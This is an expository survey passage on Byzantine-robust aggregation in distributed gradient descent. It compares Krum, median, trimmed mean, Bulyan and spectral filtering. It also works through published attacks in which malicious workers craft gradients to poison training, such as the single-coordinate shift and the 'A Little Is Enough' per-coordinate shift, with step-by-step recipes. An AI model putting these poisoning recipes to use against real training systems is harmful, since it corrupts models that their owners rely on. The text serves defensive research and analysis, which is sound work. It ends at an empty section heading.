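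No algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor. Yin and colleagues prove this for estimating the mean of a normal distribution when each worker is Byzantine independently with a fixed probability. Two normal distributions overlap almost completely if their means differ by a small fraction of their spread. If the means differ by about (f/n)/√s, the attackers can supply the few values that would tell the distributions apart, so the server receives the same data in either case. The trimmed mean reaches this limit for strongly convex losses, and the median does too when each worker has at least about as many examples as there are workers. The method of Chen and colleagues, which uses batches and the geometric median, has √(f/n) in place of f/n, which makes the Byzantine term ten times as large when 1% of the workers are Byzantine.

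Both theorems require smooth losses. For the median, the gradient of a single example must also have bounded variance and bounded skewness. The trimmed mean requires a stronger condition, that the probability of a large gradient value falls at least exponentially with its size. Yin and colleagues also cover non-convex losses, for which the same rates describe how small the gradient becomes.

The dependence on d matters more than the simplified rates suggest. The theorem for the median requires

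f/n + √( d · log(…) / (n − f) ) + 0.47 · S/√s < 1/2,

where S is the bound on skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. The square root alone must stay below one half, so there must be more than 4d honest workers, times the logarithm. A model with a million parameters would need millions of machines. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound contains a factor of d, where the lower bound has at most √d. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may not depend on d in the best possible way. For a neural network, then, the theorems say little about the size of the error.

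They tested both rules on MNIST anyway, including on a neural network. The Byzantine workers followed the protocol but trained on wrong labels, replacing each digit y with 9 − y.

| Test accuracy | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 workers Byzantine | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

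Both rules recover most of the lost accuracy, although the median remains almost seven points short on the network. These attackers were mild because they did not look at the honest gradients or take the aggregation rule into account.

### The √d problem

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes an attack on rules that compare whole vectors by distance. A distance combines the differences over all coordinates, so two vectors that differ slightly in every coordinate can be as far apart as two that differ greatly in only one. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, and in high dimension these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can therefore change a single parameter by a large amount and still be about as close to the honest gradients as they are to one another.

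In a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.001 in each coordinate, the squared distance from an honest vector to the true gradient is about dσ² = 1. Between two honest vectors it is about 2, because both are noisy. Suppose an attacker sends the average of the honest vectors with an extra amount γ added to one coordinate. The average has little noise, so the Byzantine vector's squared distance from an honest vector is about 1 + γ². As long as γ is at most 1, the Byzantine vector is no farther from the honest vectors than they are from one another. But γ = 1 is √d · σ, or 1,000 times the normal noise in that coordinate. At a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the parameter by 0.1 in a single round, while ordinary noise would move it by about 0.0001.

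Krum allows an even larger γ, because all the Byzantine workers can send the same vector. With 27 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, each vector's score is the sum of 13 squared distances. For a Byzantine vector, 11 of these are zero and the other two are about 1 + γ² each. For an honest vector, all 13 are about 2, which gives a score of about 26. Krum therefore selects the Byzantine vector whenever γ² is below about 12, so γ can reach 3.46, or √(fd) · σ. El Mhamdi and colleagues obtain the same growth with f and d in their own approximation. They add that the attacker need not spy on the other workers, since it could estimate the true gradient from its own data and add γ to that.

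Krum's convergence theorem still holds under this attack, but a neural network's cost function has many almost flat regions, some of which correspond to useless models. A few large steps along one parameter can move the model to a part of parameter space from which SGD does not return.

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their attack on Krum and the medoid, a simplified geometric median that must be one of the received vectors. On MNIST, they trained a network of about 80,000 parameters with 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, and stopped the attack after 50 rounds. Neither rule had recovered by round 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they attacked a network of a million parameters throughout training, with 18 of 39 workers Byzantine. Krum's accuracy fell by 33% and the medoid produced no useful model. Only the search through all subsets of n − f vectors kept its accuracy,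 in a smaller test with 11 workers, and it also failed when the initial learning rate was raised from 0.1 to 0.5. El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that one Byzantine worker is enough to ruin any of the known rules, but nearly half the workers in these tests were Byzantine.

*Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) later named the two levels of protection. A rule has weak Byzantine resilience if training converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Strong resilience also requires every coordinate of the output to stay close to the same coordinate of some honest gradient. The paper suggests that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with ordinary resources, because finding the most harmful vector that a rule still accepts could take 10²⁰ operations per round for 100 workers and a billion parameters. That figure assumes a precision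 of one part in a billion, which the attack above does not need, since its attacker only has to compute an average and choose one number.

### Bulyan

Coordinate-wise rules already stop this particular attack, since a value 1,000 standard deviations away ends up at the edge of the sorted list. Bulyan combines a rule of that kind with a rule that compares whole vectors. El Mhamdi and colleagues named it after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It has two stages:

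1. The server runs Krum, or another resilient rule, on the received vectors. It moves the chosen vector to a selection set and runs the rule again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f vectors.
2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

With 51 workers and f = 12, the first stage selects 27 vectors and the second averages three values per coordinate.

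The first stage may still let in vectors with one poisoned coordinate, so the second stage must provide the protection. At most 12 of the 27 selected vectors are Byzantine, so the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. The server then discards the 24 values farthest from the median. At least 12 of these are honest, and every value the server keeps is at least as close to the median as they are. An attacker can therefore shift a coordinate by no more than the spread of the honest workers' values in that coordinate.

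El Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as reducing the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d. They define σ as the standard deviation of the whole vector and divide it by √d to get the noise in one coordinate. In the notation used here, the leeway falls from about √d · σ to about σ if the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates. In the example with a million parameters, it falls from 1 to a few thousandths.

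The requirement n ≥ 4f + 3 combines the needs of the two stages. The second stage needs at least 2f + 1 selected vectors, so that the honest ones form a majority, and Krum needs at least 2f + 3 vectors in every run. Before the last of 2f + 1 runs, the server has removed 2f vectors, so it must start with at least 2f + (2f + 3) = 4f + 3. Krum's requirement also limits the number of selections to n − 2f − 2, but the 2018 paper makes n − 2f. With 51 workers and f = 12, Krum's last two runs then choose from 26 and 25 vectors, fewer than the required 27. Krum still returns a vector in those runs, but its theorem doesn't cover them. The pseudocode in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) uses n − 2f − 2 selections.

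The 2018 paper also states that Bulyan inherits the (α, f)-resilience of the rule in its first stage. The proof treats the output as an average of whole selected vectors, but Bulyan can take each coordinate from different workers. The output may therefore lie outside the convex hull of the vectors, as the example of (0, 0, 0) showed. The bound on each coordinate does not depend on this step of the proof.

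El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against the same single-coordinate attack, using 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers. On MNIST with an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and the medoid failed, while Bulyan was as accurate as averaging only the honest gradients. With a learning rate of 0.2, Krum and the medoid no longer failed, but they learned more slowly than necessary. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, and only Bulyan was unaffected. Bulyan was designed to resist this kind of attack, and the test shows that it does. The test does not cover attackers who make small changes in many coordinates at once, and an attack of that kind later defeated Bulyan.

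### What Bulyan costs

Bulyan's largest drawback is that it tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum or the coordinate-wise median. With 51 workers in total, it tolerates up to 12, compared with 24 for Krum and 25 for the median.

Bulyan takes O(n²d) time, the same order as Krum, because the server can calculate the distances once and reuse them in every run of the first stage. The median needs only O(nd) on average. Bulyan also discards information even when nobody attacks. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the effect on learning with 39 honest workers and a server set to tolerate nine Byzantine ones. Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging with very small mini-batches, but the gap became small at about 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

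Multi-Bulyan recovers more of the lost information. Each run in its first stage produces two vectors, the one Krum selects and the Multi-Krum average of the best-scoring vectors. In each coordinate, the server takes the median of the Krum selections, then averages the Multi-Krum values closest to that median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give its speed as (n − 2f − 2)/n of averaging when no worker is Byzantine, which is about 0.49 for 51 workers and f = 12, and close to 1 when f is a small share of n. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST with 11 honest workers and f = 2. Multi-Bulyan and Multi-Krum came close to the accuracy of averaging, while the median was visibly less accurate.

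The median takes less computing time than Bulyan in theory, but not always on real hardware. In the same paper's measurements on one graphics processor with ten million parameters, Multi-Bulyan was faster than the median function of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, for up to 15 workers. Its distance calculations consist of multiplications and additions, which the processor can carry out in parallel. With more workers, the median was faster because Bulyan's computing time grows with n².

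## How close any rule can come to the honest average

The guarantees described so far are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions and measure different kinds of error. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed one measure for all such aggregation rules. The measure compares the error of the output with how much the honest vectors differ, without any assumption about where the vectors come from.

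### Error relative to the honest spread

Let S be any group of n − f workers and x̄ the average of their vectors. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of n vectors and every such group S,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², with the sum over the workers i in S.

If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared distance from the output to the honest average, and the right side is κ times the honest variance. κ is called the robustness coefficient, and a smaller κ gives a tighter bound.

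In the running example, Krum and the median return 0.9. Their squared error is 0.12² = 0.0144, which is 0.27 times the honest variance of 0.0536. For the plain mean, the ratio is about 185, and an attacker can make it arbitrarily large, so the plain mean has no finite κ.

One set of inputs is not enough to establish κ for the other rules either. The inequality must hold for any seven values and for each of the 21 groups of five, because the server does not know which group is honest. Suppose the workers who sent −10 were honest and the attackers sent 1.1 and 1.4. The honest average would be −3.48 and the honest variance 28.35. An output of 0.9 would be wrong by 4.38, but the ratio would be only 0.68 because these honest workers disagree so much.

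The permitted distance from the honest average is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the honest workers' vectors, so if all honest workers send the same vector, the output must equal it. Larger mini-batches lower the permitted distance by reducing sampling noise, but they don't reduce the differences between the workers' datasets, which a later section covers. The coefficient doesn't include the gap between the honest average and the true gradient, which comes from sampling error.

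*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had compared the error with the largest distance between any two honest vectors. A single unusual honest worker can determine that distance, whereas the variance averages over all honest workers. The analysis by Allouah and colleagues also improves the older bounds. For the median with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and a model with more than 156 parameters, the older error bound is about 8.2 times the largest distance between honest vectors, while the new one implies about 2.0 times.

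### A limit that no rule can beat

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof uses a single set of inputs, in which f workers send 1 and the other n − f send 0.

Suppose first that all the workers who sent 0 are honest. Their variance is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must output exactly 0.

Now suppose instead that the f workers who sent 1 are honest, along with n − 2f of those who sent 0. The remaining f workers are Byzantine and have copied the value 0. The honest average is f/(n − f), and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The server receives the same numbers as before, so it outputs 0 again, and its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing this by the variance gives

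κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With n = 7 and f = 2, the honest values in the second case are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, their variance is 0.24 and the squared error is 0.16, so κ is at least 2/3. Even the best rule may therefore miss the honest average by 0.82 standard deviations. More computing power does not help, because the server cannot tell from the received numbers which ones are honest.

The limit rises steeply as f approaches n/2. For seven workers it is 0.2 with one Byzantine worker, 0.67 with two and 3 with three. For 51 workers it is 0.44 at f = 12, 1.8 at f = 20 and 25 at f = 25. A limit of 25 corresponds to an error of five standard deviations.

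This limit is less favourable than the one Yin and colleagues proved, under which attackers can shift the result by about f/n times the honest spread. Here the shift is about √(f/n) times the spread when f is small. If 1% of the workers are Byzantine, that is 10% of a standard deviation instead of 1%. Yin and colleagues used a normal distribution for honest workers, in which values far from the mean are rare, while the new definition allows any honest vectors, including a small honest group far from the rest.

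### What the proofs give for each rule

Allouah and colleagues proved that Krum, the geometric median, the median and the trimmed mean all have a finite κ for any f < n/2. Their Krum result is for the variant that counts one more neighbour than the original. For coordinate-wise rules, a proof for one coordinate is enough, because the squared error and the variance are sums over the coordinates. The table gives their bounds, where r = f/(n − 2f).

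| Rule | Proven κ | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 51, f = 1 | n = 51, f = 12 | n = 51, f = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 6.7 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 3,900 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 10 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 156 |
| Median and geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 11.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 2,704 |

When few workers are Byzantine, the trimmed mean's coefficient κ shrinks towards zero, but those of Krum, the median and the geometric median do not. Suppose that 25 honest workers send −1, another 25 send 1, and one Byzantine worker sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1, because the Byzantine worker makes 1 the majority value, so their κ is at least 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/49. Allouah and colleagues show that with at least one Byzantine worker, κ for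 Krum and the two medians is at least 1/3, however many honest workers there are.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, analysed another rule, based on an estimator that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The server starts from a guess and computes each vector's offset from it. It shortens every offset longer than the 2f-th longest, adds up all n offsets, divides by n − f and moves the guess by the result. Repeating this brings κ close to 2f/(n − 3f) if n > 3f. This value is 4 for n = 7 and f = 2, and 1.6 for 51 workers with 12 Byzantine. Gaucher and colleagues describe 2f/(n − 3f) as the smallest proven coefficient they know of.

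### The smallest coefficient that works

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 10 is also (f, κ)-robust for κ = 20, so the definition does not give each rule a single number. Bareilles and colleagues therefore defined κ* as the smallest κ for which the rule is (f, κ)-robust, or equivalently the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs and all choices of the honest group. Any example gives a lower bound on κ*, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers every input.

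Krum has a proven upper bound of (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f). Two honest vectors picked at random have an average squared distance of twice the honest variance, so they are about √2 standard deviations apart. Krum's choice is at least that close to its nearest neighbours, and the honest ones among them are about one standard deviation from the honest average, which adds to the first distance. The factor (n − f)/(n − 2f) appears because only n − 2f of the neighbours are guaranteed to be honest. The earlier proof combined the same two distances with a cruder inequality, which gave a constant of 6 instead of (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83.

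With n = 7 and f = 2, the upper bound is about 9.7, down from 10. The lower bound of 1.5 comes from an example in which three honest workers send 1, while the other two honest workers and both Byzantine workers send 0. The honest average is 0.6, but Krum returns 0 because four of the seven values are 0.

The proof for Multi-Krum separates the selected vectors into honest and Byzantine ones. At most f of the m selected vectors are Byzantine, so their maximum share of the average falls as m grows, and their low scores limit how far they can lie from the honest average. The upper bound is smaller than Krum's only when m is large enough. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, m must be at least 39. For n = 7, f = 2 and m = 5, the upper bound is about 7.1.

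The corresponding lower bound for Multi-Krum is about 2.7. In the example that proves it, two honest workers send −1, three honest workers send 0, and the Byzantine workers send values just below 1. The Byzantine values are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so Multi-Krum selects them and drops both −1s. Its output is about 0.4, while the honest average is −0.4.

Allouah and colleagues called their bounds tight, but Bareilles and colleagues object that the bounds are loose. They disagree partly about what "tight" means. *Fixing by Mixing* claims in its appendix only that the coefficients have the right order of magnitude when the Byzantine share stays well below one half, and that claim still holds. However, some of the constants are far too large, which matters to anyone comparing rules.

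The trimmed mean shows how large the difference can be. Bareilles and colleagues leave its κ* as an open problem, along with those of the median and geometric median, but a short calculation gives the exact value. Raising one input can never lower the trimmed mean, so attackers who want the highest output should send values above all the honest ones. The server then trims those f values and the f lowest honest values, and returns the average of the n − 2f highest honest values. Suppose that this exceeds the honest average by a. The f honest values that the server trimmed must then lie below the honest average by a(n − 2f)/f on average, and the honest variance is at least

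[ (n − 2f) · a² + f · (a(n − 2f)/f)² ] / (n − f) = a² · (n − 2f)/f.

Hence a² is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance, whether the attackers push upwards or downwards, so the trimmed mean has the lowest κ* possible for any rule. For n = 7 and f = 2 its κ* is 0.67, which is a tenth of the earlier bound and smaller than the coefficient of Gaucher and colleagues' rule. The same reasoning gives the median a κ* of (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1) when n is odd, which is 1.5 here. When the model has a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the geometric median's κ* is also at least 1.5.

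| Rule, with n = 7 and f = 2 | κ* |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.67 |
| Median | 1.5 |
| Geometric median | between 1.5 and 11.1 |
| Krum | between 1.5 and 9.7 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | between 2.7 and 7.1 |

### Choosing a rule by its coefficient

These bounds don't establish whether Krum or Multi-Krum has the smaller worst error, because their ranges overlap. Krum's worst error lies between 1.2 and 3.1 honest standard deviations, and Multi-Krum's lies between 1.6 and 2.7. Multi-Krum has the smaller upper bound, but this could be only because its proof is tighter. Settling the question would require either an example where Krum has a larger error or a proof of a smaller upper bound for Krum.

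The trimmed mean has a clearly better worst case than the other four rules, because its κ* is below their lower bounds. However, κ* describes the worst arrangement of vectors in a single round, while training depends on the arrangements that occur over hundreds of rounds. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues on MNIST, with 4 of 17 workers Byzantine and very different data on each worker, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 27% under the most damaging of five attacks. The geometric median's lowest accuracy was 58%, although its κ* is larger. A finite κ* guarantees that attackers cannot cause unlimited error, but comparing finite values of κ* is a poor way to rank rules.

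### Variance in one direction

These coefficients all multiply the total variance, the sum of the variances of all d coordinates. In the earlier example with a million parameters and noise of 0.001 in each, the total variance is 1. With 51 workers and f = 12, even the trimmed mean may then be 0.67 away from the honest average, which is two-thirds of the length of the noise in a whole gradient.

Some methods from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with corrupted data, depend on the largest variance of the honest vectors along any single direction rather than on their total variance. This quantity is smaller because it is only the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, while the total variance is the sum of all the eigenvalues. One such method, spectral filtering, looks for vectors that contribute unusually much to the variance in the direction where it is largest.

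*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) credits the basic filter to work by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) and Steinhardt (2018). Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, adapted it into a version called CAF, which works as follows:

1. The server gives every vector a weight of 1.
2. It computes the weighted mean and finds the direction in which the weighted vectors vary most. If the variance in that direction is the lowest so far, it stores the mean.
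3. It measures each vector's squared distance from the mean along that direction and reduces the vector's weight in proportion. The most distant vector drops to zero.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights add up to less than n − 2f, then outputs the stored mean.

The running example has only one direction. The first weighted mean is −2.13, and the two values of −10 are farthest from it, so their weights drop to zero. The honest values keep between 80% and 87% of their weight, and the next mean is 1.01. After one more reduction the weights add up to 2.7, below n − 2f = 3, so the server stops and returns 1.01, close to the honest average of 1.02.

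The advantage of filtering appears in high dimension. Distances do not reveal the Byzantine vectors in the single-coordinate attack that defeated Krum. Suppose 12 of 51 workers use this attack on the million-parameter model, all adding 1 to the same coordinate of the honest average. Honest noise points in a different direction for each worker, but the 12 Byzantine vectors are all shifted in the same direction. As a result, the variance of all 51 vectors is about 0.18 along the poisoned coordinate and about 0.02 in any direction that contains only honest noise. The filter therefore picks out that coordinate. In the first round it reduces the Byzantine weights to zero, and the honest vectors keep about 91% of theirs.

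Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan prove that CAF's squared error is at most

[ 6f(n − f) / (n − 2f)² ] · (largest honest variance in any one direction).

CAF's guarantee has the same coefficient that *Fixing by Mixing* proved for the trimmed mean, 3.9 for 51 workers with 12 Byzantine, but multiplies it by the largest variance in one direction instead of the total variance. The total variance can be at most d times the largest variance in one direction, where d is the number of parameters. It can also be at most n − f − 1 times as large, because n − f vectors can differ from their own average in at most n − f − 1 independent directions. For 39 honest workers the ratio is therefore at most 38, even with a million parameters. In the example with evenly spread noise, the ratio is close to 38, and CAF's guarantee permits an error of about 0.32, compared with the trimmed mean's 0.67.

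If honest workers disagree mainly along a few directions, filtering has no such advantage. With the exact coefficient for the trimmed mean, CAF has the better guarantee only when the total variance exceeds 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the largest variance in any one direction. This threshold is 8.7 for 51 workers with f = 12, and 10 for seven workers with f = 2. In the second case CAF cannot have the better guarantee, because the ratio for five honest vectors is at most 4.

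### What filtering requires and costs

The original filter stops when the largest variance falls below a threshold, so the server must know an upper bound on the honest variance. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) notes that the error grows with this bound, which may be far above the true variance. CAF avoids this by keeping the best mean it has found, so the server needs to know only f.

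Some versions also tolerate fewer Byzantine workers than CAF, whose guarantee covers any f < n/2. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) adopted filtering because it can withstand a constant share of Byzantine machines even as the dimension grows, but the paper's theorem assumes a share of at most one quarter. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proves that a randomised filter keeps the original error bound when at most one twelfth of the inputs are corrupt, which would be 4 of 51 workers.

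The slowest step in CAF is finding the direction of largest variance. Calculating it directly requires the full covariance matrix, which has d² entries, or a trillion for a million parameters, and CAF would then take O(f(nd² + d³)) time. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan instead use the power method, which starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix until it settles on that direction. The server can compute each product from the n received vectors without storing the matrix. Each round removes at least one vector and the filter stops after at most 2f rounds, so the total time falls to O(fnd log d). For 51 workers, f = 12 and a million parameters, that is about three times Krum's n²d if we ignore the constants. The server could also work from a 51 × 51 table of inner products between the vectors, which takes n²d time to fill in once, the same order as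 Krum's distances.

A slower alternative searches all groups of n − f vectors for the group whose largest variance along any direction is smallest. It has the same guarantee up to a constant factor, but its running time grows exponentially with f.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 10 honest workers, adding random noise to protect the privacy of the training data. Such noise spreads over all the parameters, which suits a spectral filter. When the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST with f = 5 and on Fashion-MNIST with f = 3, nearly the same as without attackers. The best of the trimmed mean, median and geometric median reached just over 50%. Multi-Krum matched CAF on Fashion-MNIST under this attack but did much worse in the other tests. The proven guarantees do not explain CAF's lead on MNIST. With 10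 honest workers, the total variance is at most 9 times the largest variance in one direction, but for f = 5 CAF's bound is better than the trimmed mean's only if this ratio exceeds 12.

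## Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

A finite robustness coefficient still lets attackers move the server's output by some multiple of the honest standard deviation. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a shift of this size can ruin a model. In its attack, the Byzantine workers all push in the same direction, changing every parameter by about as much as honest values vary. Attackers in earlier experiments had sent enormous vectors or, in the attack that motivated Bulyan, had changed a single parameter by a large amount.

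The attacker does not need to see any honest worker's gradient. If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, gradients computed honestly on the attacker's own machines are a sample of what honest workers send.

### How the attacker chooses its values

The Byzantine workers first compute the gradients they would send if they were honest. The attacker then does the following:

1. In each coordinate j, it calculates the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of its own f values.
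2. It works out how many honest workers it needs to form a majority with its own. This number is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. It looks up the z for which Φ(z) = (n − s)/n. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, so about s of n workers should lie further out.
4. Every Byzantine worker sends μⱼ + zσⱼ in every coordinate.

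The attacker can subtract zσⱼ instead of adding it. If at least s honest values lie beyond the Byzantine value, more than half of all values are at or beyond it, and the Byzantine value becomes the median. Rules that average the values nearest the median then keep the Byzantine values, because their distance from the median is zero.

Staying inside the honest spread helps an attacker against rules that use distances, such as Krum, Bulyan and the mean around the median, because these rules would discard extreme values. It gains nothing against the plain median, which extreme values would move at least as far. Baruch and colleagues regard it as a strength of the attack that the same vector works against all of these rules, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the server uses.

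In the preprint's example, 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so s = 2. The formula gives Φ(z) = 48/50 = 0.96, so z = 1.75.

This formula counts all 50 workers as possible outliers, although only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the Byzantine value. On average, about one of those 26 lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, rather than two. The version of the paper submitted to NeurIPS appears to have corrected this. A review published by NeurIPS (2019) gives the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which is 24/26 here and lowers z to 1.43.

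Even at 1.43, two is only the expected number of honest outliers. If the values are normally distributed, at least two of the 26 lie beyond 1.43 in about 60% of coordinates, and beyond 1.75 in only 28%. The preprint's claim that the attacker controls the median "with high probability" is therefore too strong. But the attacker loses little in the other coordinates, because the median there depends on the highest honest values, which are also far from the mean.

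### The experiments used larger shifts than the formula allows

Baruch and colleagues ran their experiments with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine. They used z = 1.5 on MNIST, explaining that they chose a value below 1.75 to leave room for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. But 1.75 is the value for 24 Byzantine workers out of 50. With 12 out of 51, the attacker needs 14 honest workers' values to lie beyond its own, so it has to stay much closer to the mean.

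| Setting | z from the preprint's formula | z from the reviewer's formula | z used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, n = 50, f = 24 | 1.75 | 1.43 | none |
| MNIST, n = 51, f = 12 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR10, n = 51, f = 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.0 |

For CIFAR10, the paper reports a Byzantine share of 20%, or about 10 of 51 workers. In both experiments, the shift was at least twice what either formula allows, so the argument about controlling the median does not explain the results.

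The attack can still work because a value can survive trimming without being the median. Baruch and colleagues use "trimmed mean" to mean the average of the n − 2f values nearest the median, the same operation as in Bulyan's second stage. Suppose that honest values are normally distributed and 10 of 51 workers send values one standard deviation above the honest mean. The median then moves up by about 0.3 standard deviations. Only about 20 honest values are closer to it than the Byzantine ones, so the rule, which keeps 31 values, includes all ten Byzantine values. The output moves by about half a standard deviation, compared with 0.2 for the plain average.

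The same calculation gives about 0.3 for Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean, which trims equally from both ends. According to the preprint, all versions of the trimmed mean should give similar results, but here the version matters considerably. At the MNIST setting of z = 1.5 and f = 12, the Byzantine values are right at the edge of what the tested version keeps.

### The attack on seven workers

In the running example, suppose both Byzantine workers send 0.75. This is 0.27, or 1.17 honest standard deviations, below the honest average of 1.02, and one honest worker sends an even lower value, 0.7.

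| Rule | Output | Error | Error in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.17 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Plain mean | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Krum selects 0.75, the attackers' value. Its three nearest neighbours are the other 0.75, the honest 0.7 and the honest 0.9, so its score is 0.025. The honest value with the lowest score is 0.7, at 0.045, and its score is low because the two Byzantine values are close to it. The trimmed mean drops one of the Byzantine values and keeps the other. The plain mean, which was off by more than 3 when the attackers sent −10, now comes closest to the honest average.

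### Why Krum prefers the attackers' vector

In high dimension, Krum can choose the Byzantine vector even when it is shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the squared distance between two honest vectors was about 2. The attackers' vector is the average plus a shift of z standard deviations in every coordinate, with almost no noise, so its squared distance from an honest vector is about 1 + z². At z = 1 this is also about 2, so the attackers' vector is no farther from the honest vectors than they are from one another.

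The Byzantine vectors are also identical, which lowers their scores. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, Krum adds up 39 squared distances for each vector. For a Byzantine vector, nine of these are zero and the other 30 are about 2, giving a score of about 60. An honest vector scores about 78, so Krum selects a Byzantine one.

The single-coordinate attack exploits the same gap. Krum's distances are the same whether an attacker puts the whole displacement into one parameter or spreads it over a million. Bulyan stops the concentrated version, but it still allows every coordinate to shift by about the honest spread, which is enough for an attack spread over many coordinates.

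By this calculation, when 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine, Krum should reject the attackers' vector once z exceeds about 1.36, but Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected it at z = 1.5. Real gradients are less regular than the calculation assumes, since some honest vectors are much noisier than others and the noise in different coordinates may be correlated.

### What happened to the models

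The networks came from the Bulyan paper. With plain averaging and no attack, they reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 accuracy was low even for the time. The following year, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reported 91.7% on CIFAR10 when only honest workers took part.

Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift had to be to do harm by having all 51 workers shift their values, with no defence on the server.

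| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

These are the highest test accuracies reached at any point in training, so they don't show any later decline. The attack did more damage on CIFAR10. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR10 being a harder task, on which honest workers' gradients differ more, so that each standard deviation is a larger shift relative to the gradient.

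In the next experiment, only a minority of workers attacked. On MNIST, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, while the plain average did best. The order was the same on CIFAR10, with 20% of workers Byzantine and z = 1.0. For CIFAR10, the preprint gives the losses relative to the original accuracy, and the last column converts them.

| Rule | Relative loss on CIFAR10 | Remaining accuracy |
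|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean (nearest the median) | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |

Krum's 20% is almost exactly the accuracy in the first experiment when every worker shifted its values by one standard deviation. This would be expected if Krum selected the Byzantine vector in nearly every round, since its output would then contain the full shift. Krum also lost 33% of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were Byzantine. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage can increase the attackers' share. If all 12 Byzantine vectors on MNIST are among the 27 it selects, their share rises from 24% to 44% before trimming.

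One reviewer of these experiments objected that three models on small datasets with a single arrangement of workers were not enough to validate an attack. In the conference version, Baruch and colleagues added CIFAR100, which has 100 image classes instead of ten. Another reviewer noted that the paper did not specify whether the 12 Byzantine workers could see the honest data. If they could not, the claim that the attack works without such access would rest on estimates from 12 vectors. The mean of 12 values is typically off by about 0.29 standard deviations, which is tolerable for an attacker aiming at a shift of 1.5 standard deviations but substantial for one aiming at 0.36.

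A later paper by other researchers, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describes the attack as the hardest in earlier work and repeats it in several settings, including one with 24 of 50 workers Byzantine and a shift of about 1.5.

### Why averaging did best

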